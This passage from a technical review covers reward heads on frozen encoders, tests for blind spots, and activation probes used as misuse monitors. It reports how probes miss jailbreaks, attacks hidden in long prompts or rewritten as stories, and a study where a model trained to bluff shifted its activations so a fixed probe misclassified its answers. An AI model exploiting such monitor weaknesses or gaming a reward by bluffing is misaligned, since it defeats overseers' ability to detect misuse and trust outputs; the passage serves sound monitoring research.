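The heads trained on altered captions did not reduce hallucination in this best-of-16 test either. They ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but they could not tell which of 16 real captions was the most accurate. Li and colleagues then trained a head on 3,462 pairs of the generator's own right and wrong outputs, labelled by automatic checks. This cut the share of captions that mention an absent object by 5.1 percentage points compared with the generator's default output. The head's score on VL-RewardBench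 was 61.5%, down from 67.9% for the head it replaced. The frozen model had contained useful information about these errors, but the earlier training pairs had not taught the head to use it. (The same automatic check supplied the caption labels and measured the result, so the improvement may be narrower than it looks.)

Heads helped more on hard questions about counting and spatial relations. The 8B generator's default answer was right 48% of the time, and the 2B head's choice from 16 candidates was right 62%. But the candidate to which the untrained 2B model assigned the highest probability was right 60% of the time, so most of the gain did not require a trained head.

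### Frozen heads as training rewards

Xie and colleagues tested whether a small frozen model can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Their judge receives a science question, a response and one criterion from a scoring guide, and a linear head on the last token's vector predicts whether the response meets the criterion. The labels come from GPT-4o. On Qwen3-1.7B, the head reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 over the two labels) of 0.835, compared with 0.443 when the same model generated its verdicts as text. The head was right and the generated verdict wrong on 33.0% of the 4,518 decisions, and the reverse was true on 7.8%.

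Part of this gap exists because the head had training examples and the generating judge had none. Fine-tuning the 1.7B model on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the score of its generated verdicts to 0.708, which closed about two thirds of the gap. On the other dataset, whose criteria were more uniform, the fine-tuned judge scored 0.902, higher than the 0.875 scored by the head on the original frozen model. The result therefore shows that a small model can contain judgments it does not express well, but not that a head is always the better readout.

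The researchers then trained a separate 4B model with each judge as the reward, and GPT-4o scored the results on the same kind of criteria.

| Reward | Judge's macro-F1 on fixed responses | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.232 |
| Head on frozen 0.6B model | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Head on frozen 1.7B model | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Head on frozen 4B model | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Head on frozen 8B model | 0.864 | 0.506 |
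| Generated verdicts from 8B model | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate judge produced the weakest trained model. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger heads gave many responses scores near the maximum, which left GRPO, the training algorithm, with few differences to learn from. The head's final step can compress the differences between outputs, so they receive nearly the same reward even if the backbone represents those differences.

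The 1.7B head also took only 2.3 hours to judge, against 25 for the 8B generating judge. The quality comparison is somewhat biased toward the heads, because they were trained to imitate GPT-4o, which also did the final scoring. In a blind check of 100 examples, members of the research team preferred the model trained on the 1.7B head's reward to the untrained one 72 times, so the improvement was not just an artifact of GPT-4o's scoring. The check did not include the model trained on generated verdicts.

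### Do separately named heads measure separate things?

Developers may prefer several named heads to a single score because they can then see whether a response lost points for accuracy or for clarity. Wang and colleagues' system averages the scores from its five heads to produce the reward. Most of what the heads needed was already in the original model. When the backbone was frozen without first being adapted, the average over four benchmarks fell only from 66.0% to 64.7% for the 4B model and from 68.1% to 66.0% for the 8B model.

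To check whether each head measured the quality it was named for, Wang and colleagues took 200 good responses and made five copies of each, damaging a different quality in each copy. In all five sets, the score for the damaged quality fell most on average. But the heads were far from independent. Damage to clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.929 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the score for complying with the request by 0.858. The heads also differed greatly in sensitivity. Damage to accuracy lowered the accuracy score by only 0.153, so a factual error may lower a response's scores much less than poor organization does.

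ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, has 19 linear heads with names such as helpfulness, safety and honesty. On 1,600 responses from a public preference dataset, the rank correlation was 0.94 between the helpfulness and correctness scores and 0.86 between safety and honesty. The weight vectors of the 19 heads are nearly orthogonal, so similar weights explain only a small part of these correlations.

The rest can come from the embeddings. For two linear heads w₁ and w₂, the correlation between the scores is

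w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Suppose that an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and the heads have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The weight vectors are at right angles, but the covariance of the scores is 9 − 1 = 8 and each score has a variance of 10, so the correlation is 0.8. If the first coordinate is something like overall quality, both heads mostly measure that.

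A head can have its own concept despite high correlations on ordinary responses. ArmoRM's verbosity head scored the preferred response higher in only 39% of pairs in the public preference data, but it scored the more verbose response higher in 95% of pairs that differed mainly in verbosity. The helpfulness head did worse on a similar test. In pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, it scored the more helpful response higher 67% of the time, and the safety head did so 71% of the time. A developer who penalizes low safety scores may therefore largely be rewarding general helpfulness.

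### What a reward model inherits from its backbone

The backbone also affects which responses a reward model prefers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used word lists from psychology to study ten open reward models. Those built on Llama preferred words related to agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma preferred words related to communion, meaning warmth and connection to others. The difference appeared even with identical preference data and training procedures, and the researchers traced it to the word probabilities of the original language models. It also persisted across different sources and amounts of preference data.

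Christian and colleagues studied fine-tuned reward models, in which training can change the backbone. A head on a frozen backbone has fewer ways to remove such a bias, but it can still give little weight to the features involved if the training pairs penalize them.

Some unwanted preferences lie largely along one direction in the embedding. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that adding an expression of doubt to correct answers lowered the accuracy of five reward models by 22.6% on average. They computed the average difference p between the vectors of hesitant and direct answers and scaled it to length 1. They then removed this direction from each vector h by replacing it with h − (p · h)p before applying the reward head. This reduced the bias, and the same method worked for response length and for the position of an answer in a list. It worked poorly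 for sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user, and for a preference for the writing style of particular models. These biases seem to be spread over more directions or to depend on context.

Compressing the representation can remove useful features along with harmful ones. An information bottleneck is an added layer with a penalty on how much information passes through it. It is meant to remove irrelevant features and keep the important ones. Liu and Shukla, in *Compression at a Cost*, trained reward models with such a layer on safety preferences. They then compared the representations before and after the layer using sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into more interpretable features. The spurious features disappeared completely, but features relevant to safety also became weaker. Reward models without the bottleneck had a higher average score on RewardBench.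 The backbone had represented the safety features here, but the added layer weakened them before they reached the head.

### Probes as safety monitors

AI companies also use small heads, called probes, to monitor deployed language models for misuse. The monitored model already computes its internal vectors, so a probe adds very little computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs that several developers have published.

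| Developer | Processing of each token | Combination over tokens | Unit that gets a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Linear | Rolling average | One turn |
| Google | Small neural network | Attention within sliding windows, then the maximum | Whole conversation |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Attention that favors recent tokens | One turn |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Recurrent network | One request, action or explanation |

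How a probe combines tokens can decide whether it works at all. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for cyberattack requests on vectors from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their results informed the monitors Google has deployed. The simplest probe averages a linear score over all tokens. The probe they selected computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge that receives the prompt as text.

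| Error | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
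| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because a short request barely changes the average. If a request of 100 tokens is hidden in 900,000 tokens of code, it makes up about one part in 9,000 of the average. To raise the average by 1, each of its tokens would have to score about 9,000 higher than normal. CLIP's pooled embedding has the same problem, but here the developer can fix it without changing the backbone, because each token's vector is still available.

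Another result confirms that the long prompts had not erased the information. A probe that uses attention over the whole prompt missed 87.9% of the attacks in long prompts when trained only on short ones, but 1.3% when trained on long prompts as well. Adding the long prompts made training take 22 times as much compute, so Kramár and colleagues looked for a design that could learn from short prompts alone.

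A probe can also be used to select which cases to send to a judge that needs more compute. In Google's tests, sending the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or the judge alone, though the error bars are wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) supports the same arrangement. Its probes were trained on synthetic conversations and had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real datasets that differed from the training data. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) fitted a linear probe to all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe's errors overlapped less with a separate classifier's errors than those of two separate classifiers did with each other, which makes combining the probe with a classifier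 more useful.

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a probe for the company's Beam model. It has about 350,000 weights and gives a new score after every token. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations, many of them about security work. It flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. Kimi K3, a general language model with a written policy, caught 72.7% of the harmful passages.

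These figures probably make the task look easier than it is. A language model labeled the passages using a multi-step procedure, and those it could not classify with confidence were left out of both training and testing. The probe also did worse on short, isolated requests, catching 78.7% of harmful ones and flagging 5.7% of harmless ones. General language models did better on these requests when few false alarms were allowed.

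### Harms the model does not recognize

For detecting misuse, a probe on the protected model has an advantage over a separate encoder. A model usually has to understand a request to help with it, so a request it can't understand is less dangerous. If a user hides instructions in a code that the model cannot decipher, the probe may miss them, but the model will not follow them either. A separate classifier, however, can fail to decipher a message that the protected model understands.

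But a model might understand a task without representing it as harmful. In Google's tests with attacks rewritten as stories, an automatic judge had confirmed that the model's answers were harmful, so the model had understood enough to help. The selected probe still missed 42.5% of these prompts. The model's vectors may have contained the necessary information in a form that the probe had not learned to use, or the model may never have represented the purpose behind the story. We can't tell which from the miss rate alone.

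The advantage disappears when the model causes harm because it lacks a relevant fact. Suppose that a model recommends a poisonous plant as food, and its vectors represent the plant's name but not the danger. A head trained on labelled examples could learn to penalize that name, because the labels would supply the missing fact. It would have no basis for penalizing another poisonous plant that was not in the examples. The error rates above do not cover this situation, because they do not separate harms that the model recognized from harms it did not.

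More elaborate readouts can have their own blind spots. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail on particular concepts. Linear probes could still identify the hidden concepts from the same models' vectors, even when those models were refusing to answer or discussing something else. The problem in that case was in the readout, so an oracle's failure to report a danger is not good evidence that the model does not represent it.

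### When the monitored model is still learning

Xie and colleagues' reward comes from a separate model whose weights never change, so two responses that share an embedding at the start of training still share one at the end, even though the policy changes. With a probe on the policy itself, they may not, because each update changes the network that computes the embeddings. The probe's score is g(φ_θ(x)), where θ is the policy's weights, so the score for the same input can change while the head g stays fixed.

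Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show in *Honesty Is a Race* how large this change can be. They trained a 3B language model on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model received a guaranteed reward for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof, but was rewarded for answering "underivable" only if a program accepted its supporting evidence. When the guaranteed reward was high enough, the model learned to answer "derivable" almost every time.

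Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe to distinguish derivable from underivable puzzles. They then applied the unchanged probe to ten models that had learned to bluff. Its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99, so the models still represented the difference. But the underivable puzzles now scored higher, and at its original threshold the probe classified 55 to 98% of them as derivable. In models that ended up honest, the same probe and threshold were right 91 to 99.6% of the time.

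A shift in scores can do this without making the two groups harder to separate. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with averages two standard deviations apart and the threshold halfway between them. About 16% of the underivable puzzles are on the wrong side. If training raises all scores by two standard deviations, the AUROC stays at about 0.92, but 84% of the underivable puzzles are now on the wrong side. Setting a new threshold with fresh labelled examples would restore the original accuracy.

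The probe was not part of the reward in these experiments, so the shift was a side effect of learning to bluff. A monitor with a fixed threshold would have erred in the same direction as the model's answers, when it was most needed. Using the probe's score as a reward could add direct pressure towards outputs that mislead the probe. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether probes remain reliable under such pressure. A separate frozen scorer's representation does not drift, but the scorer cannot detect that the policy still represents the correct answer while giving the wrong one.

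## How can one test for a harm that an encoder does not represent?

If developers can name a harm, they can collect examples with and without it and check which readouts distinguish the two sets. Suppose a kitchen robot's reward comes from a frozen encoder, and the robot should put a knife down with the handle towards the person next to it. Before training the robot, developers can test whether the encoder's output depends on which way the knife points.

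### Pairs that differ only in the harm

The test starts with minimal pairs, which here are pictures of the same table that differ only in the direction of the knife. A developer can easily make them in a simulator by turning the knife 180 degrees and rendering the scene again. In one experiment, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou similarly pasted two cut-out objects on a plain background and moved them around a common center in steps of 90 degrees. In each set, the two pictures that show the objects side by side use the same two positions, with the objects swapped.

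For real photographs, the developer can use an image-editing model. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) made 1,510 pairs this way, starting from unsafe photographs with written explanations of what made them unsafe. A language model turned each explanation into a short instruction, and an editing model carried it out. A vision-language model then answered about five yes-or-no questions to check that the edit had changed the right thing and nothing else. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by hand. They turned unsafe pictures into safe ones and not the reverse, because an unsafe picture usually has one thing wrong with it, while there are many ways to make a safe picture unsafe.

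As a result, every safe picture in these pairs is an edited one, and a probe could score well just by detecting traces of the editing. This worry is realistic because *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) found that linear classifiers on frozen encoders can detect how a camera took a photograph. One remedy is to pass both pictures through the editor and make a harmless change to the unsafe one. Another is to test on unedited photographs. Helbling and colleagues did this with linear probes trained on 2 to 32 examples per class, and found that adding the edited pictures to the training data improved the results.

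Someone also has to look at the test images, because automatic rules can accept poor examples. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou built a larger test from labelled photographs, their rules accepted a person 32 pixels in size as "a person to the left of a bus". Stricter rules reduced the clean set from 12,248 items to 6,761.

### The size and direction of the shift

For each pair, the developer computes the difference between the two embeddings, d = φ(harmful) − φ(harmless), and compares its length with the lengths of the shifts that harmless changes cause. If turning the knife moves the embedding by 0.05 and dimming the lights moves it by 0.3, a similarity score will mostly reflect the lighting.

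A small shift in the embedding is a useful warning that the encoder may not represent the harm. Helbling and colleagues found that their pairs of safe and unsafe pictures were closer together in CLIP's embedding space than the most similar safe and unsafe pictures in the original collection. LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, made more errors on the closer pairs. Overall, though, eight vision-language models were only 0.2 to 5.0 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures than on the original collection.

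A small shift also does not prove that the information is missing. Image encoders scored below chance by similarity in the four-view test. Cao and colleagues then fine-tuned a vision-language model on the same task with its image encoder frozen, and the model's accuracy in unseen rooms rose from 21.9% to 41.8%. This encoder was not one of those in the similarity test, but its output clearly contained usable information about the edits.

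The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose every difference has length L and the differences from any two pairs have an average cosine of c. With many pairs, the average difference is about L√c long. If L is 0.1 and c is 0.5, the shared part is about 0.07 long, and a linear head may be able to use it. If c is zero, the average shrinks towards zero as the developer adds pairs. Then no single direction works for all the pairs, even if the two pictures in each pair are easy to tell apart.

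Mostajabdaveh and Zhou use a formula that relates these quantities to accuracy. Assume that the harmful and harmless embeddings have normal distributions with the same covariance Σ and averages that differ by Δμ. A linear head with weights w and a threshold halfway between the groups is then right with probability

F( w · Δμ / (2 √(wᵀΣw)) ),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When w came from ordinary captions about left and right, this formula predicted the measured accuracy to within 1.6 percentage points on average. The best possible weights, w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, gave a predicted accuracy of 93.5%, while the captions achieved 50.2%. A developer can therefore estimate how much a better linear readout would help before training one.

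### From a linear probe to a fine-tuned encoder

The next step is to train a linear probe on the pooled embedding and test it on combinations not in the training data, such as new knives on new tables. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou split their photographs so that no pair of objects appeared in both the training and test data. They also chose the probe's weight penalty using only the training data.

If the linear probe fails, the developer can try stronger probes, then repeat the test on the patch tokens and middle layers, and finally fine-tune the encoder on the same labels. The fine-tuned encoder's performance is a rough upper limit on what the task and data allow.

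| What succeeds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the pooled embedding | A linear reward head can learn the distinction from suitable training pairs |
| Only larger probes on the pooled embedding | The information is present, but a linear head can't use it |
| Only probes on the patch tokens | Pooling removed the information |
| Only probes on middle layers | Later layers removed it or made it harder to read |
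| Only the fine-tuned encoder | The pictures show the difference, but the original encoder does not preserve it in a form that the probes could use |
| Nothing | The pictures may not show the difference, or the labels or the amount of data may be inadequate |

In the last case, the developer can show people the pictures at the resolution the encoder receives. If people can't tell which way the knife points either, the developer needs a better camera or larger images.

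Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's experiment with pasted objects is an example of the third pattern. Linear probes on the pooled embeddings of ten encoders almost always recovered whether the two objects were side by side or one above the other, but they recovered which object was on the left only 46 to 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. Small neural networks and two other nonlinear methods did little better. However, a fixed rule applied to the patch tokens chose correctly among all four arrangements 81 to 99% of the time.

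The probes did better on real photographs of two objects, possibly because only one object moves in those photographs. A probe can then succeed by finding roughly where that object is, without representing which object is where. On photographs of cluttered scenes, the probes performed at chance again. A developer who had tested the encoder only on the simple photographs would have been too confident in it.

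Fine-tuning gives a useful ceiling on accuracy only if the readout can use what the encoder learns. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch, some with a correct spatial relation in every caption. With the usual similarity score, the average accuracy on left and right was still 50.0%. A developer who wants a ceiling should therefore train the encoder and a head together on labels for the harm, rather than fine-tune on captions and measure similarity.

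### When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

A probe can learn a task from its own training examples even if the encoder does not represent the property in a general way. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's vectors. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, the probe can only succeed by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

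| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was much better at memorizing. Comparing layers by accuracy alone can also be misleading. A linear probe on the model's second layer was 0.6 points less accurate than one on the first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher.

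In the knife test, a control task could give each table a random label. If the probe can learn these labels, it can recognize individual tables and may have memorized which ones had badly placed knives. Memorization helps much less on new tables, so control tasks matter most when the same objects appear in both training and test data.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy in the control task is therefore pure memorization, which makes it a poor imitation of the real problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. A probe that needs a complicated rule or many examples uses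 more bits, even if it ends up accurate. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline.

Shuffling the labels is a simpler control. The developer randomly reassigns the labels among the pictures and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, to see how high accuracy can get by luck. A single probe performing at chance has an expected accuracy of 50%. If the developer tests 24 layers on 200 items and reports the best one, the expected accuracy rises to about 57%, assuming that the layers' errors are independent.

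Shuffling labels within groups can reveal whether a probe relies on a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a language model's internal vectors, from different points in its written reasoning, would help it solve a task directly. Vectors from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among vectors from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes outperformed the controls in all 50 cases, so they must have detected more than position. In the knife test, the developer could shuffle labels among pictures of the same kitchen. If a probe trained on those labels still does well, it has learned which kitchens tend to have badly placed knives.

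When the harm depends on who is doing what to whom, the test also needs a baseline that represents the parts of a scene but not how they fit together, like the bag-of-words control for CLIP. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) gives a short proof that such a baseline cannot favor the correct caption for both a scene and its swapped version. Let i be the image embedding, which is the same for both scenes because they contain the same parts. Let t and t′ be the embeddings of the original and swapped captions. The correct caption's lead is i · (t − t′) for the original scene and i · (t′ − t) for the swapped one. These add up to zero, so at most one can be positive.

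An encoder that represents only the parts can therefore be right on half the pictures but never on both pictures in a pair. This is a good reason to report how often a model gets both right, as Li, Koh and Du did for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used two further checks that take almost no extra work. They averaged each picture's embedding with that of its mirror image, which gives both pictures the same vector. A probe on these averages must be right exactly half the time, so any other result would indicate a bug. They also repeated their caption tests with the opposite caption, and found that one encoder mostly favored unflipped photographs regardless of the caption. It scored the original photograph above its mirror image 63.1% of the time with the correct caption and 62.1% of the time with the opposite one. Without the second figure, the first could have been mistaken for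 a weak ability to tell left from right.

### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

Suppose a probe is right on 100 of 200 test pictures. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 57%. The result is compatible with a true accuracy of 55%. If the probe tends to get related pictures all right or all wrong, the interval is wider.

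A safety classifier with 55% accuracy would be of little use, but the same accuracy could matter in a reward model because optimization can magnify a small but consistent difference in scores. The developer would need about 780 independent test pictures to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55%, and about 9,600 to narrow the 95% confidence interval to one percentage point either way.

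A probe can fail because it is the wrong kind or had too little training data, and more test pictures do not fix this. One way to check is to add a signal of known strength to the embeddings and see whether the probe finds it. In their test with pasted objects, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou planted an artificial label that was as strong as the left/right signal they were looking for and that no linear probe could read. Their nonlinear probes recovered this label 97.8 to 100% of the time. Their failure to recover left and right from the same data is therefore much better evidence that the information is missing than an ordinary failed probe would be. It still does not rule out information in a form that none of the probes could use.

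Running the same test on another encoder can also help identify the cause of errors. Li and colleagues applied ADR, their fixed rule for reading positions from patch tokens, to the same photographs with two encoders. The estimated positions contradicted the true relation 147 times with CLIP and 36 times with SigLIP 2. The photographs and the rule were evidently good enough for most cases, so the additional errors with CLIP suggest a problem with its encoder. If both encoders had failed equally often, the cause would have remained unclear.

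### Harms that nobody has named

To build minimal pairs, a developer must know what to vary. Analysing the embeddings alone cannot find the remaining blind spots, because clustering, outlier detection and more powerful probes, like a reward head, cannot separate a harmful picture from a harmless one with the same embedding.

Every method therefore needs an outside reference that can distinguish the two pictures, such as a person, a second encoder, another sensor or the original pixels. The reference also misses some harms, and any that the encoder misses too will remain hidden.

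### Disagreement between two encoders

A second encoder is a cheap reference because it needs no labels. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, built a system called MultiMon to find failures of CLIP's text encoder. It works in three steps:

1. It compares all pairs of sentences in a large collection and keeps the 150 that are most similar in CLIP but have a similarity below 0.7 in a separate language encoder.
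2. It gives these pairs to a language model and asks what general types of failure they show.
3. It has a language model write new pairs for each type and checks whether CLIP gives them similar embeddings too.

With GPT-4, MultiMon found 14 types of failure, including negation, quantifiers such as "few" and "many", and differences in time. For 12 of them, CLIP also encoded at least half of the new pairs very similarly. The researchers gave new pairs to five image generators and judged that the generators made errors on 80% of them, compared with 20.5% for a baseline. When GPT-4 had to guess CLIP's failures without the 150 pairs from the search, it named only 2 of the 14 types.

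The results also depended on the sentences that MultiMon searched. It found the failure with differences in time only in a collection of photograph captions, and the failure with numbers only in another collection. If no sentence in a collection describes a harm, the search can't find that harm. To look for failures relevant to self-driving cars, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt restricted the search to related sentences. A developer could similarly restrict a search to pictures from a robot's workplace.

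*Eyes Wide Shut?* applied the same idea to images, searching for CLIP-blind pairs with DINOv2 as the reference. Later methods compare whole groups of images instead of single pairs. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) finds clusters that one encoder separates clearly and another does not. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) present a related method for visualizing such differences. They first tested it on models with known differences, a sensible check for any search of this kind.

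Disagreement shows only that the two encoders organize the inputs differently. The reference encoder may separate two pictures because of a texture difference unrelated to harm. Pairs from such a search are therefore best used as candidates for the probe tests, after a person has described how they differ.

### Reconstructions and metamers

Another approach is to try to reconstruct the input from its embedding. The developer trains an image generator to produce pictures from embeddings alone, then generates many pictures from the embedding of one photograph. Details that stay the same across these pictures are probably in the embedding, while details that vary may be missing. For example, if the photograph shows a knife and a person, and the knife points towards the person in half of the pictures, the embedding may not record the knife's direction.

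Reconstructions can mislead in two ways. A generator that has learned how kitchens usually look will fill in missing details with plausible guesses, and a weak generator may fail to use details that the embedding contains. The developer can check for the second problem by encoding the reconstructions. If a picture with the knife turned the wrong way has almost the same embedding as the original, the two form a near-collision, whatever the generator's faults. Generators can also help train encoders. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP by inverting a generator that makes pictures from CLIP embeddings, which improved CLIP's average results on MMVP-VLM, a benchmark of visual details.

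Model metamers need no trained generator. The term comes from the study of vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to people. To make one for a network, a program starts from noise x′ and adjusts its pixels to minimize

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖²,

where x is a real picture. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this for networks that process images and sounds. People often could not recognize the metamers generated from a network's late layers, although the network classified them in the same way as the originals. Other networks often could not recognize them either, so much of what a network ignores seems to be peculiar to that network.

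Such inputs are unsurprising. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which a small CLIP model reduces to 512. To a first approximation, any picture can therefore be changed slightly in at least 150,016 independent directions without changing its embedding. Nearly all of these changes look like faint noise and have nothing to do with harm, so a safety test is more useful if it searches only realistic scenes, for example by adjusting the positions of objects in a simulator instead of single pixels. A person then has to judge whether any of the matching scenes is harmful.

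### A policy's own best-scoring outputs

The most important blind spots are those a policy will reach when developers train it on the reward. Developers can look for them directly by briefly training a policy, or by generating many outputs and keeping the highest-scoring ones, and then having people review the results. This is how Black and colleagues found that their image generator was writing numbers into its pictures.

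Optimization makes this kind of search efficient. In the earlier example, where a level set held 10% of a policy's outputs, training raised the harmful share of all outputs from 1% to about 4.5%. A reviewer who examines 100 random outputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one harmful output before training and a 99% chance afterward. Even if a reviewer finds no harm in 300 outputs, the true rate of harmful outputs could be about 1%.

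Reviewers need information that the reward does not use, such as full-resolution pictures, other camera angles or the simulator's record of what happened. If they see only the small picture given to the encoder, they too may miss a scratch on the table. It also helps to hide the scores from them, so that a high score does not influence their judgment.

For language, Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search. To find good responses that score too low, they start with a policy trained on human preferences. At each step, the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search chooses the token v that minimizes

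r(x, y + v) − α log π(v | x, y),

where y is the response so far and α sets how much the text should stay close to what the policy would normally write. To find bad responses that score too high, they train a second policy on reversed preferences and choose tokens that raise the reward.

The method relies on a separate model, Gemini, to judge whether each result is actually good or bad. Random changes and prompts based on known attributes found bad responses with high scores but mostly failed to find good responses with low scores. The guided search found both. With a reward model built on Qwen, it also found failures involving other languages, without instructions to look for them.

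This search still starts from text that one of the two policies is likely to write, so a short search may miss reward model failures that longer training would uncover.

### Audits that miss a bias that has moved

Developers who find a flaw in a reward usually correct it and check the new reward on a fixed set of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that this check can't show whether the correction worked. Unwanted features of a response, such as length and a confident tone, tend to correlate with one another and with quality. If the reward no longer favors one, training may push the policy towards another.

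They demonstrated this with a three-billion-parameter language model. They trained it using a standard reward model, with and without a length penalty, and compared four runs per setting. The table shows the results without the penalty and with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a response | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
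| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the correction had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy about where they started, so the penalty must have caused the change.

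Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores computed on a fixed set of responses are not enough to determine how a correction will affect a policy, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of each response. They construct four cases with the same reward, correction and responses, but different starting policies. In the first case the correction succeeds, in the second it succeeds but also shifts the policy towards a different bias, in the third it replaces one bias with another, and in the fourth it removes something useful. Every score computed on the responses is identical in all four cases.

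How much training increases overconfidence depends on the starting policy. Suppose that, after the correction, overconfident answers have a reward advantage of 2β, where β is again the weight of the KL penalty. Training then raises the share of overconfident answers from 1% to about 7% for one starting policy, and from 20% to about 65% for another. A test on fixed responses gives the same result for both policies.

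Methods more complex than simple penalties can have the same problem. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that removes the correlation between reward and length. On one set of responses, it reduced the average correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they used the corrected rewards to choose the best of several answers to maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of the five reward models. They also tested removing a bias direction from the embedding, which Fein and colleagues had proposed for reward heads. This still improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models.

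None of the 30 published corrections reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias rather than moved it elsewhere. Many of the papers tested a policy that had used the corrected reward, but they did not report what happened to other biases.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two different starting policies, either in a short training run or by choosing the best of several outputs. The developer should then measure true quality as well as changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. They prove that comparing the policies before and after the correction is enough to tell the four cases apart if the developer measures quality correctly and tracks every relevant bias. In practice, nobody has a complete list of biases, and a frozen encoder may not represent a bias that is missing from the list.

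## What repairs a blind spot, and at what cost?

The easiest repair depends on where the information was lost. If the frozen encoder's output still contains it, a new head or readout may be enough. For example, a linear map largely fixed CLIP's binding in simple scenes, and a fixed rule on patch tokens raised left/right accuracy from about 50% to 90%. A judge that generates its verdict can also extract more than a linear head can, but it uses more compute per judgment.

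No new readout helps if the encoder's output lacks the information. The developer then has to add another source or change the encoder.

### A second encoder

A reward model that receives the outputs of two encoders is forced to score two pictures the same only when both encoders map them to the same point. Adding a second encoder can therefore remove collisions (different pictures that the model can't tell apart) but not create any, as long as both outputs reach the reward head intact.

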